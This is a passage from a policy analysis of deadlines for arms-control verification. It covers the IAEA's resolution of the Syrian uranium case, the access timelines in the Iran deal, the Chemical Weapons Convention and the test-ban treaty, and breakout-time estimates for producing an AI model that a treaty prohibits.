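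The laboratories had found many particles of processed natural uranium there. Grossi told the Board on 8 September 2025 that some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making reactor fuel (quoted in Shetty (2025), *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria*). The new authorities said they had no information that could explain the particles.

Ten months later, on 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about a site it had never declared and invited inspectors to examine it. Grossi went there in August. He said the inspectors tore down walls and squeezed through narrow passages to reach the hidden material (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes of it was reactor fuel, and the rest was scrap and waste. The Lebanese outlet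 Lebanon24 quotes an IAEA count of 8,808 fuel rods.

In a joint statement with Grossi, which Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reproduces, Syria said it had acted on its own initiative. Israeli and US officials gave a different account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). They said Israel had been watching a store of nuclear material, which it called "Site 99", for about two years and had bombed the entrances soon after Assad fell. The United States and Israel then discussed what to do about the material for more than a year. When the Americans raised the matter in Damascus, Syrian officials said they had not known the material was there. In the summer of 2026, Israel detected movement near the site and suspected that Syria was trying to reach the uranium. Washington asked Israel to hold off and brought in the IAEA.

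The IAEA has not said whether Site 99 is the place in Syria's letter, as Ynet points out, but the dates fit closely. Both accounts may be partly true, because a government can freely choose to disclose something it learned from others. If both describe the same place, intelligence services again knew where to look long before the inspectors did. When Grossi told the Board about the particles in September 2025, other governments had been watching the storage site for some time.

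Rumours of the uranium were much older. In *Assad's Uranium Inventory*, Hibbs (2013) reports that unnamed sources told him and several news outlets that Syria was hiding 50 tonnes of it, probably near Damascus. He was wary of the tip, and noted that nobody looking for the uranium was known to have seen any. The IAEA could not get in to check for thirteen years. The figure turned out to be close to the weight of the fuel rods.

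None of this required a new technique. Inspectors had already wiped surfaces for uranium particles at Dair Alzour in 2008, and the rest of the work was digging, opening rooms and weighing metal. Axios quotes Charles Lister of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, who thinks the new government was eager to settle inherited problems that could hurt its international standing. It could also admit the truth with little harm to itself, because it was Assad's government that had lied.

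Forty-six days after Syria sent its letter, the IAEA reported that its questions were resolved, and the Board closed the case eight days later. But the whole process took 21 months from Assad's fall. Some of that time must be due to the condition of a country coming out of a civil war, but even a willing government does not guarantee a settlement within weeks.

### What late resolution was still worth

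The most tangible gain was control of the uranium. The store held roughly seven significant quantities, at about 10 tonnes each. If Syria had declared it, inspectors would have aimed to detect a diversion within a year. They first saw it almost nineteen years after the air strike. Natural uranium metal cannot be used directly in a weapon, but a state with a working reactor could use it to produce plutonium. In 2013 some governments feared that it would end up in Iran. Inspectors have now counted it and put cameras on it, and Syria has filed the accounting reports and design information that Assad's government withheld.

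The Syrian government says the material will remain in Syria. The US officials who spoke to Axios in August had expected the IAEA to remove it from the site by the end of the year. Grossi left the choice to Syria and said he only needed to know where it was, "until the last gram".

The investigation also confirmed the 2011 judgement. Inspectors returned to the excavation at Dair Alzour on 29 August 2026 and saw cooling infrastructure consistent with a reactor. The Associated Press' *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) gives the IAEA's conclusions about the three related locations. One was for processing uranium or making fuel, another for storing building materials, and the third for storage and "planned reprocessing activities", which means separating plutonium from spent fuel. The governments that had voted for the finding on the basis of "very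 likely" were right. This is only one case, but it is some evidence that a board can act on a careful technical judgement without waiting for proof.

The physical evidence of Syria's programme lasted better than knowledge of it. Particles could still be analysed in 2024, about seventeen years after the strike, and the buried cooling system survived the levelling of the site. *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (Zappei and Colborne, 2026) reports that Grossi thought it "very possible" that Syria had set off explosions there to hinder an investigation. The officials now in charge could not explain the particles and said they had not known about the uranium until somebody told them.

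That leaves much of the history open. The Institute for Science and International Security complained that the IAEA's report did not describe the project's full scope or North Korea's part in it, and Grossi said nobody had asked him to investigate the North Korean connection further. Britain's representative wanted to know where the uranium came from (Farrey (2026), in *Syria*). The reactor's purpose is also disputed. Its design and the planned reprocessing point towards weapons, but Grossi said intentions "cannot be judged". Robert Kelley, a former director of IAEA inspections, told Zappei (2026), in *Syria no longer under UN nuclear watchdog probe*, that there was no evidence of a Syrian weapons programme and that the plutonium may have been meant for North Korea.

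Inspectors visited two more locations on 19 August and found no nuclear material or equipment, but the IAEA was still waiting for the sample results when it wrote its report (Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*). The Board closed the case anyway, adopting by consensus a text from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. The text also encouraged Syria to continue the excavation and asked Grossi to report what it found.

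This was a better deal than the one over Iran in 2015, because Syria had disclosed the uranium and placed it under safeguards, and the remaining questions were mostly about the past. Its weakness is that Syria still has no additional protocol, though Britain and the European Union both urged it to adopt one. If a later government in Damascus stopped cooperating, inspectors would have much the same legal rights as in 2008.

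## Putting deadlines on access and disputes

Syria could turn down requests for three years partly because its safeguards agreement had no deadline for answering them. Negotiators did include such deadlines in three other agreements. The first is the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six other governments and the European Union. The second is the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, which bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. The third is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force.

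| Procedure | Time limit | What it covers | If governments cannot agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran deal: undeclared site | 24 days from the request | Access | Five of eight participants can decide |
| Iran deal: complaint about a breach | 35 days | Explanation and talks | The complainant may go to the Security Council |
| Iran deal: Security Council | 30 days | Punishment | Sanctions return |
| Chemical weapons: challenge inspection | 108 hours from the inspectors' arrival | Access | The inspection goes ahead |
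| Test ban: on-site inspection | 96 hours to a vote, six days to arrival | Access | There is no inspection |

### Twenty-four days to enter a site in Iran

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) reproduces the text of the Iran deal. The deal's access procedure applied to places that Iran had not declared. The IAEA first had to tell Iran why it was concerned and ask for clarification, and the deal set no limit on how long this exchange could last. If Iran's explanation was inadequate, the IAEA could request access in writing, and the time limit ran only from that request.

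The two sides had 14 days to agree on access or another way to resolve the concern. If they failed, the dispute went to the Joint Commission, which included all eight participants. Under the JCPOA's *Annex 4*, the commission had to meet within three days of a request about access. It had seven days in total to advise on what Iran should do, by consensus or by a vote of at least five members. Iran then had three days to carry out the decision.

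France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union together had exactly the five votes needed for a decision, so Iran, Russia and China could not block one. After the United States left the deal in 2018, the other four would have needed a vote from Russia or China.

Nobody could force Iran to open the building on day 24. But defying the commission would itself have been a violation, as a guide to the procedure by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, pointed out. The IAEA would not have had to prove what was inside. This resembles a finding under paragraph 19 of the safeguards template, but adds a fixed date after which a refusal counts against the state.

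The deal's procedure for access disputes was already in place in 2020, when Iran kept inspectors out of two undeclared places for seven months. But the IAEA had requested access under Iran's safeguards agreement and additional protocol, so the dispute went to the Board, which had no such deadline. Under the deal's timetable, Iran would have had to let the inspectors in by late February instead of late August.

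### Was 24 days too long?

Critics said the 24 days would give Iran time to clean up. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed inspections* contrasts the procedure with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that the April 2015 outline had seemed to promise. Iran would actually have more than 24 days' warning, because the IAEA had to explain its concern before it could request access.

Defenders replied that uranium is very hard to remove completely, and the record supports them. Iran had about six months to refit the Kalaye Electric workshop in 2003, and inspectors still found enriched particles. In Syria, uranium particles survived for about seventeen years. A state that had enriched uranium in a secret plant could not have counted on erasing the traces in 24 days.

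But weapons work that uses no nuclear material, such as testing detonators or modelling an explosion on a computer, may leave nothing that a swipe sample can detect. Equipment and containers can be removed overnight. Inspectors who find only particles know that uranium was present, but they may spend years asking what it was for, as they did over Turquzabad. The critics were therefore right about some of the evidence that matters most in judging a state's intentions. Satellite images can partly make up for this by showing a hurried clean-up, which is itself suspicious, but inspectors won't know from the clean-up what was removed.

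NIAC's other defence was that no other international instrument let the IAEA force access to a suspicious site in this way. That seems right for the IAEA, whose special inspections have no time limit. It is not true of arms control in general, because the Chemical Weapons Convention already required access less than five days after inspectors arrived.

### Sanctions that return unless the Council stops them

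A participant that believed Iran was breaking the deal could complain to the Joint Commission, and Iran could complain about the others. The commission had 15 days to settle the matter. Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once then had another 15 days. The commission had up to five more days to consider the board's non-binding opinion. After these 35 days, a dissatisfied participant could stop carrying out its own commitments or notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance".

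The notification started a 30-day clock. A permanent member can normally veto a resolution that imposes sanctions, but Resolution 2231 required the Council to vote on a resolution to *keep* the sanctions lifted, so a veto would restore them. If that resolution failed, all the earlier UN sanctions returned at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day. If no member had proposed the resolution within ten days, the Council's president had to, so nobody could stop the clock by declining to call a vote. Only the complaining state could stop it alone, by reporting that the issue had been resolved.

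Without extensions, the IAEA's request for access would lead to restored sanctions in at most 89 days (24 + 35 + 30). No other procedure in the nuclear cases had fixed steps leading from a refusal of access to a penalty.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the last part of the mechanism in 2025. Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*, reports that they had offered to extend it beyond its October expiry if Iran took steps to make its nuclear programme more transparent. The talks failed, and the three countries notified the Council on 28 August. On 19 September the Council voted on keeping the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *10,001st Meeting* records four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, so no veto was needed to defeat the resolution. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and again got only four votes,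 according to Reuters' *Russian and Chinese push to delay return of Iran sanctions fails at UN* (2025). The sanctions returned at midnight on 27 September, as the EU's diplomatic service confirmed the next day in *Iran* (EEAS, 2025).

So the 30-day clock worked as its drafters intended, even though two permanent members opposed the result. The earlier steps worked much less well. The three European governments first took Iran to the Joint Commission in January 2020, but members could extend the commission's 15-day limit by consensus, and the dispute was still unresolved more than five years later. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), opponents argued that the Council's clock could start only after a referral through the deal's own procedure. UN News (2025) reports that Russia's ambassador said the Europeans could not invoke the penalties while failing to meet their own obligations,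 while Britain's ambassador called invoking them "entirely legal".

A similar dispute had arisen in 2020, when the United States claimed that it could still start the countdown after leaving the deal. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), the United States argued that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving the deal did not change this. The UN sanctions did not return that year. Any agreement that copies this mechanism should state exactly who may use it, what they must do first, and whether they lose the right by breaking or leaving the agreement.

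The 30-day limit also doesn't restrict how long governments can wait before starting the process. Iran had been enriching uranium to 60% since 2021, though the deal's limit was 3.67%. The European governments waited about four years and acted only when their power to restore the sanctions was about to expire. They had reasons to wait. They could restore either all the UN sanctions or none, and Iran had said it would treat restored sanctions as grounds to abandon its commitments. A government that can impose only the maximum penalty will probably hesitate to use it for anything less than a major breach, and may hesitate even then.

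The sanctions didn't get inspectors back to the uranium either. The response time only began at midnight on 27 September, since sanctions work through lost trade and depend on other governments to enforce them. The resolution protected some contracts companies had already signed with Iran, which would have slowed the effect further.

### How the deal bought a year

The deal's deadlines were meant to shorten the time needed to settle disputes and respond. Its negotiators also lengthened the time Iran would need to break out, that is, to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon. American officials estimated that this could have taken two to three months before the deal and would take about a year under its limits.

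Two limits on Iran's enrichment mattered most. For ten years, Iran could keep no more than 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type, the IR-1, at Natanz, which limited how fast it could enrich uranium. For fifteen years, it could also keep no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which limited how much of the enrichment work it could do in advance.

A rough calculation shows why the deal needed both. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which depend on the masses of the product (P), the waste (T) and the feed (F), and on how enriched each of them is:

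work = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

Here p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in the three streams. One significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235, or 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. The 300 kg of hexafluoride contained about 203 kg of uranium, of which 7.4 kg was uranium-235. Iran would have had to get the rest from natural uranium, which takes far more work to enrich. The times below assume that each IR-1 does about 0.9 units of work a year, a typical outside estimate.

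| Stock at 3.67% | Work for one significant quantity | Time with 5,060 centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 5,400 units | 14 months |
| 300 kg, the deal's limit | About 4,400 units | 12 months |
| 1,240 kg | About 1,500 units | 4 months |

(The calculation leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste from natural uranium and 0.7% in the waste from the enriched stock.)

With the same centrifuges, a stock of enriched uranium about four times the limit would have cut the breakout time from a year to four months. More centrifuges would also have shortened it. Iran kept another 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges at Fordow, where the deal banned uranium, and using them for enrichment would have cut the 12 months to about ten. Iran could also have reinstalled the centrifuges it had put in storage. But rearranging the equipment takes time, and the IAEA was monitoring the stored centrifuges.

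Inspectors could ask for daily access to Natanz and get remote readings from meters and electronic seals there, so they would probably have noticed a breakout at the declared plant within days. Even if the dispute then took the full 89 days, about nine months would have remained for sanctions or another response to take effect. To make a secret plant harder to build and supply, the deal also let the IAEA monitor uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the main moving parts of centrifuges for 20.

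By late 2024, Iran's estimated breakout time had fallen to two weeks or less, which was shorter than the 24 days allowed for access. The deadlines made sense only while the limits on equipment and material held. The limit on centrifuges was due to expire after ten years and the access procedure after fifteen, so the margin between breakout time and the access deadline would have shrunk even if everyone had complied.

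### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the tightest timetable. Under its *Article IX*, a member that suspects another can ask for an explanation, which the other must give within ten days. The suspecting member can also skip this step and request a challenge inspection of any place on the other's territory, declared or not.

The convention's Executive Council, made up of 41 governments, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only if three-quarters of all its members agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If the Council is divided or does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. This makes it very hard for the accused state's friends to block an inspection.

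The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out the next steps almost hour by hour.

| Latest time | What the accused state must do |
|---|---|
| 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country | Start recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
| 24 hours | Accept the requested boundary of the site or propose another |
| 36 hours | Bring the inspectors to the boundary |
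| 108 hours | Give access inside it |

The state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. Once they reach the site, the two sides have 72 hours to settle any disagreement about the boundary. If they can't agree by then, the state's proposed boundary applies, but it has to include the whole area the accuser asked for. The 108-hour limit for access still holds, so arguing gains the state a few days at most.

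During those days the inspectors watch the exits. They can film the traffic and check departing vehicles, which makes it harder to remove large equipment. But they cannot search people or private cars, so people can still take out small objects and documents. The Iran deal had no rule for watching the exits during its 24 days.

Inside the site, the state may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit what the inspectors test for in their samples, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors have 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more. A preliminary report is due within 72 hours of their return to base and the final report within 30 days of the inspection, so the accuser could have the findings about six weeks after requesting the inspection.

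The Council must review the report "as soon as it is presented" and consider whether the state has broken the convention, but it has no deadline for deciding. The convention limits how long a state can delay access but, like the IAEA's system, sets no deadline for finding a violation or punishing it.

No government has ever requested a challenge inspection, though governments have accused each other of violations. Cuba, for example, accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) finds that states tend not to use such procedures when a great power backs the suspect. A government may also fear revealing its intelligence, inviting a challenge in return, or sending inspectors to a site where they find nothing. The right to challenge may still deter some cheating, because a state planning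 a violation can't be sure that nobody will request an inspection. But this deterrent probably weakens the longer the right goes unused.

### Six days to a suspected nuclear test

The drafters of the test-ban treaty had reason to want quick inspections because the physical evidence of an underground explosion fades. Aftershocks that could help locate the explosion die away, and the most useful radioactive gases decay. Half of any xenon-133 is gone in about five days. A quick inspection can establish whether the explosion was nuclear, although it comes too late to prevent it.

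Under the treaty text published by CTBTO (2022), the organisation set up to implement it, a government can base its inspection request on data from the treaty's worldwide sensor network, its own lawful technical intelligence, or both. The accused state hears of the request within six hours and has 72 hours to explain itself. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and the inspectors must reach the country within six days of it. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, each state must choose its points of entry so that inspectors can reach any inspection area from at least one of them within 24 hours.

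All of these steps depend on the Council's vote, which the state requesting the inspection must win. At least 30 of the 51 members must vote in favour, so the request fails if 22 vote against, abstain or stay away. A state with enough friends on the Council could therefore defeat a request in four days, without refusing anyone entry or making its own behaviour look suspicious.

Once the inspection is under way, the burden falls on members who want to stop it. The inspectors must send a progress report within 25 days of the Council's approval, and they then continue unless a majority of all members votes within 72 hours to stop them. They have 60 days, and a majority can give them 70 more. Any drilling also needs majority approval, and drilling can be the only way to get a sample from deep underground.

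The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty sets no deadline for a finding or a penalty. The strongest step open to governments is to bring the issue "to the attention of the United Nations", which Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt* (2026) takes to mean the Security Council. According to the same article, the treaty enters into force 180 days after every country on a fixed list has ratified it, and some had not done so as of September 2026. The sensors are already running, but the inspection procedure can't be used until the treaty is in force, so its timetable is untested in a real dispute.

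### Which delays a deadline removes

Deadlines work best against refused access. It's easy to tell whether inspectors have entered a building, and a state that keeps them out past the deadline has broken a rule whatever the building contains. In the second Iran investigation, though, a 24-day limit would have cut only about six months from the 76 between the first samples and the finding. A deadline could also speed up laboratory work, but it can't make a measurement conclusive.

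Inadequate explanations took up most of the remaining time. A deadline can force a state to answer, but not to answer truthfully. Iran met the dates in the 2015 road-map, which the nuclear deal listed among its transparency and confidence-building measures (Iran Watch, *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?*, 2015). It also answered on time in 2022, but questions stayed open both times. An inspection agreement therefore also needs to specify what happens when the head of the inspectorate rejects an answer.

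The 30-day rule in the Iran deal is the strongest model for that step, because inaction brought sanctions back. It is also the riskiest, because a false alarm could have restored them if one participant believed it and the Council did not agree to keep them lifted. A safer version might automatically impose a smaller, reversible penalty, such as a temporary halt to the disputed activity, while the inspectors finished their work. Governments may be reluctant to accept even that. Resolution 2231 says that the Iran deal sets no precedent for any other state, and *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) concludes from 31 arms control agreements that strict verification has depended more on political conditions than on how dangerous the weapon is. The Iran deal had the fourth-highest score in the paper's ranking, but the United States still left it after three years.

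A deadline's effect depends on when it starts. In North Korea's case, a limit that ran from Blix's formal request for a special inspection would have affected only the last 51 days before the finding. Starting it when inspectors first ask a question would solve part of this problem, but inspectors might then hesitate to ask. Andersson Sundén and colleagues go further, proposing that under a future AI treaty an anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection. No government would then have to make an accusation, which is the problem that has kept challenge inspections unused. But governments would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an anomaly, and a threshold low enough to catch a careful violator would also trigger inspections of many innocent sites.

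## Estimating how long a prohibited AI capability takes to produce

Outsiders could calculate Iran's breakout time from its stock of uranium and its number of centrifuges. An agreement on AI needs a similar estimate. Developers produce an AI model in a training run, a very large computation that sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. The run's length depends on how much computation it needs and how many chips the developer has.

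As with conversion times, the estimate depends on how much of the work is already done. A violator of an AI agreement might start with no data centre, a data centre full of idle or diverted chips, a model that needs further training, or copied weights. The time needed ranges from years to hours.

### The length of a training run

Training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

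FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that make up the computation. Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the developer gets in practice, which is below 100% because chips often wait for data. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that specialists often use as a unit of computing capacity, has a top speed of 989 teraFLOP (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP) per second. The table assumes 40% utilisation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compared eight proposals for international agreements, is the source of the proposed treaty limits in the table.

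| Size of run | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest proposed ban | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days | 6 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 4 years | 146 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest proposed ban | 8 years | 293 days |

The 40% is fairly generous. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for ordinary training and 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error and spends much of the time generating its attempts. At 15%, training would take 390 days instead of 146. A developer can save time, though, by using less precise numbers, which the chips process faster.

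Assumptions like these explain some of the differences between published figures. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, while the formula above gives 18 days. The shorter estimate is presumably based on lower-precision arithmetic and high utilisation.

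A run of 146 days would not be unusual. A researcher at Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, wrote in a comment under *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* that recent large runs, such as Meta's Llama 3, often took up to 90 days. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects this growth to stop at about nine months, possibly around 2027, because beyond that length a developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms.

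A simple calculation reproduces this limit. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A training run of length L provides computing time in proportion to L, but uses the technology available when it starts. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the run's effective compute is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40 per year, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

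This limit might not hold under an AI agreement. If the agreement stopped research on algorithms and only chips kept improving, the best length for a training run would rise to about 40 months. A violator that could not replace its hidden chips would have even less reason to delay starting. The four-year run on 10,000 chips, which no company would attempt today, could then make sense, although inspectors would have four years to find it.

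### Four starting points

A violator with no data centre must build one. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the usual construction time at one to two years for a site with hundreds of thousands of chips, and two to three years for the largest sites. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years among the sites Epoch AI tracks. But Elon Musk's company xAI completed its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100 chips, in 122 days. Building a site and then completing the 146-day run would take about nine months at xAI's record pace, or 17 to 29 months if construction took the usual one to two years.

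A larger site would shorten the training run but take longer to build. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 megawatts, so a gigawatt could power roughly a million, enough to finish the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 15 days. According to Quartz (2026), xAI aimed to bring its second site, Colossus 2, to a gigawatt in 12 months, the fastest of five such projects due in 2026. Construction and training together would take longer than with a copy of the first Colossus, so a violator in a hurry would probably choose the smaller site.

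All of these times hold only if the builder can get the chips. Buying tens of thousands of them on the open market takes about half a year, and would take longer if an agreement tracked every new chip.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, uses the record construction time for a data centre to set the notice period for withdrawing from a treaty. He recommends four months so that members can withdraw soon enough to stay ahead of a state outside the agreement that has acquired chips and started to build. That is reasonable for a state that still has to build, but a state with a suitable data centre has already done the construction that the four months allow for.

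If the violator already has the data centre and the chips, only the run remains. It would take about five months on 100,000 H100s, or 13 months at the lowest utilisation that Denain and Wu assume for ordinary training. The chips might come from a lawful business that stops serving customers, or from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, in breach of US export controls. Its median estimate, 660,000, is more than six times the number in this example. But the estimate covers the whole country, not a single owner, and the violator would have to gather the chips in one place or link them well enough to work together.

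A violator could reach the lowest proposed limit with rented chips. Epoch AI calculates that 1,000 rented H100s can perform about 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, and customers can usually rent that many within days. An agreement with such a low limit would therefore have to cover cloud companies and their customers.

The third starting point is an existing model that lacks only the prohibited capability. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. 1,000 H100s would reach that limit in about three days at 40% utilisation, or in six to 23 days at the lower utilisation rates of reinforcement learning. The drafters set the limit by judgement, and nobody knows how much further training a dangerous capability would need. If it needed a tenth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the training would take 15 days on 100,000 chips.

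Many people could start from this point, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. These open models are only slightly behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year.

A violator who has copied a model's weights does not need to train one. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and that a model whose training required 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Copying a terabyte takes just over two hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection. A few chips would serve only a few users, though, and running thousands of copies at once would require many more.

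| Starting point | Work left | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| No data centre | Build for 100,000 H100s, then train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 9 months at record pace; usually 17–29 months |
| 100,000 idle or diverted H100s | Train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 5–13 months |
| An existing model | Further training | Days to weeks |
| Copied weights | Copy and install | Hours to days |

A planner should use the shortest time that applies to each party. For a government with a large AI industry, that is unlikely to be the time in the first row.

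### How quickly the requirement falls

Researchers keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability by improving model design, training methods and data. If the computation needed fell to a third each year, then after one year a developer could match the model from the 146-day run in about 49 days (146 ÷ 3) on the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses the same rate in chips: a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

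The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, which covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only the first and largest stage of training. Ho and colleagues later estimated about sixfold, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds 16-fold to 60-fold for 2023–2025, depending on the averaging method. The post's forecast for the following year is about 20-fold, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold.

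Ho, who also led the earlier estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range of twofold to 50-fold. The published estimates he collected run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error margins. He adds that his own guess might change from day to day.

| Yearly gain | The 146-day run after one year | Time until 10,000 chips can do it in 146 days |
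|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 73 days | 40 months |
| 3-fold | 49 days | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 15 days | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 2 days | 7 months |

The last column matters most to inspectors, because a site with 10,000 chips is much easier to hide than one with 100,000.

The estimates differ so much partly because the data are limited. Companies rarely disclose how much computation they used, and the tests of capability go out of date within a few years. With few models to compare, a chance difference can look like enormous progress. If a new model needs only a fifth of the computation to match one released a month earlier, extending that rate to a full year gives a reduction by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its method could produce this figure if used carelessly.

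The estimates also measure different things. MIRI's is for matching a capability that somebody has already reached. Part of that gain probably comes from distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of the computation. A violator can use distillation only to copy a capability that already exists. If an agreement prohibits only models beyond today's best, the fastest estimates probably overstate the danger.

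Some improvements also help large runs much more than small ones, which complicates the estimate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training models with older and newer designs at small scale. Most of the gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and from better balancing the size of the model with the amount of data. Both changes help more as runs grow. The paper estimates that in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved 20-fold in a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in the usual estimate.

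This would help an agreement that limits the size of runs, because violators on small clusters would gain less from new algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping unless computation also grows. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the lowest threshold proposed for a ban, so they are weak evidence about runs at the scale a treaty would cover. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily. And if researchers could not use larger runs, they would have more reason to look for improvements that work in small ones.

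### The work around the final run

The formula covers only the run that produces the finished model. Before that, developers test ideas at smaller scale, prepare data, and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development in 2024. Their estimates for two Chinese companies, over slightly later periods, are 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax.

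If the same 100,000 chips had to do all this work in sequence, a project with a 146-day final run would take about four years at OpenAI's ratio and 21 months at MiniMax's. These figures overstate the delay because the spending includes research for other products and companies run many experiments at the same time. Failed jobs and idle periods also mean that a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on the final run. Still, the ratios show that a developer attempting something new needs more than the 146 days of the final run.

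Obtaining training data also takes time. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. People do much of this work, so more chips would not speed it up greatly.

A violator could do most of this work before breaking any rule, because small experiments and data preparation would probably be legal under an agreement that limits only large runs. The IAEA plans for a fully prepared state, and that is a sensible assumption for AI too. A violator could also learn from others what works. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, and MiniMax fits that pattern. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its model Claude. Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

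AI systems can now do some of the research, which could shorten both the preparation and, by improving the algorithms, the final run. How much they help is hard to measure. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that most tests of AI on research tasks lack a human score for comparison, and that many are simpler than real frontier work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, completed very demanding work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and 8% a year later. This suggests that programmers are getting more done, but it does not show how much faster anyone is finding better algorithms.

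Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no additional chips or people. In his model, AI must take over research tasks fast enough that the remaining human tasks don't limit progress. The amount of research AI does per chip must also rise fast enough for the same chips to cover the added tasks. He estimates a rate of return for each, and progress accelerates only if both are above one. His estimates are 3.45 for the share of tasks and 1.07 for research per chip, but both ranges extend well below one. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations.

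That 49% is not a forecast, because the model leaves out the chips needed for training and experiments, and a shortage for either could slow progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review that found the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and test. Algorithmic efficiency is a source of uncertainty here too. Tadepalli attributes 45% of the uncertainty in his result to its rate of improvement, more than to all his other inputs combined. If research did accelerate, the yearly efficiency gain would rise, and an estimate of production time could be out of date within months.

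### Where the comparison with nuclear material fails

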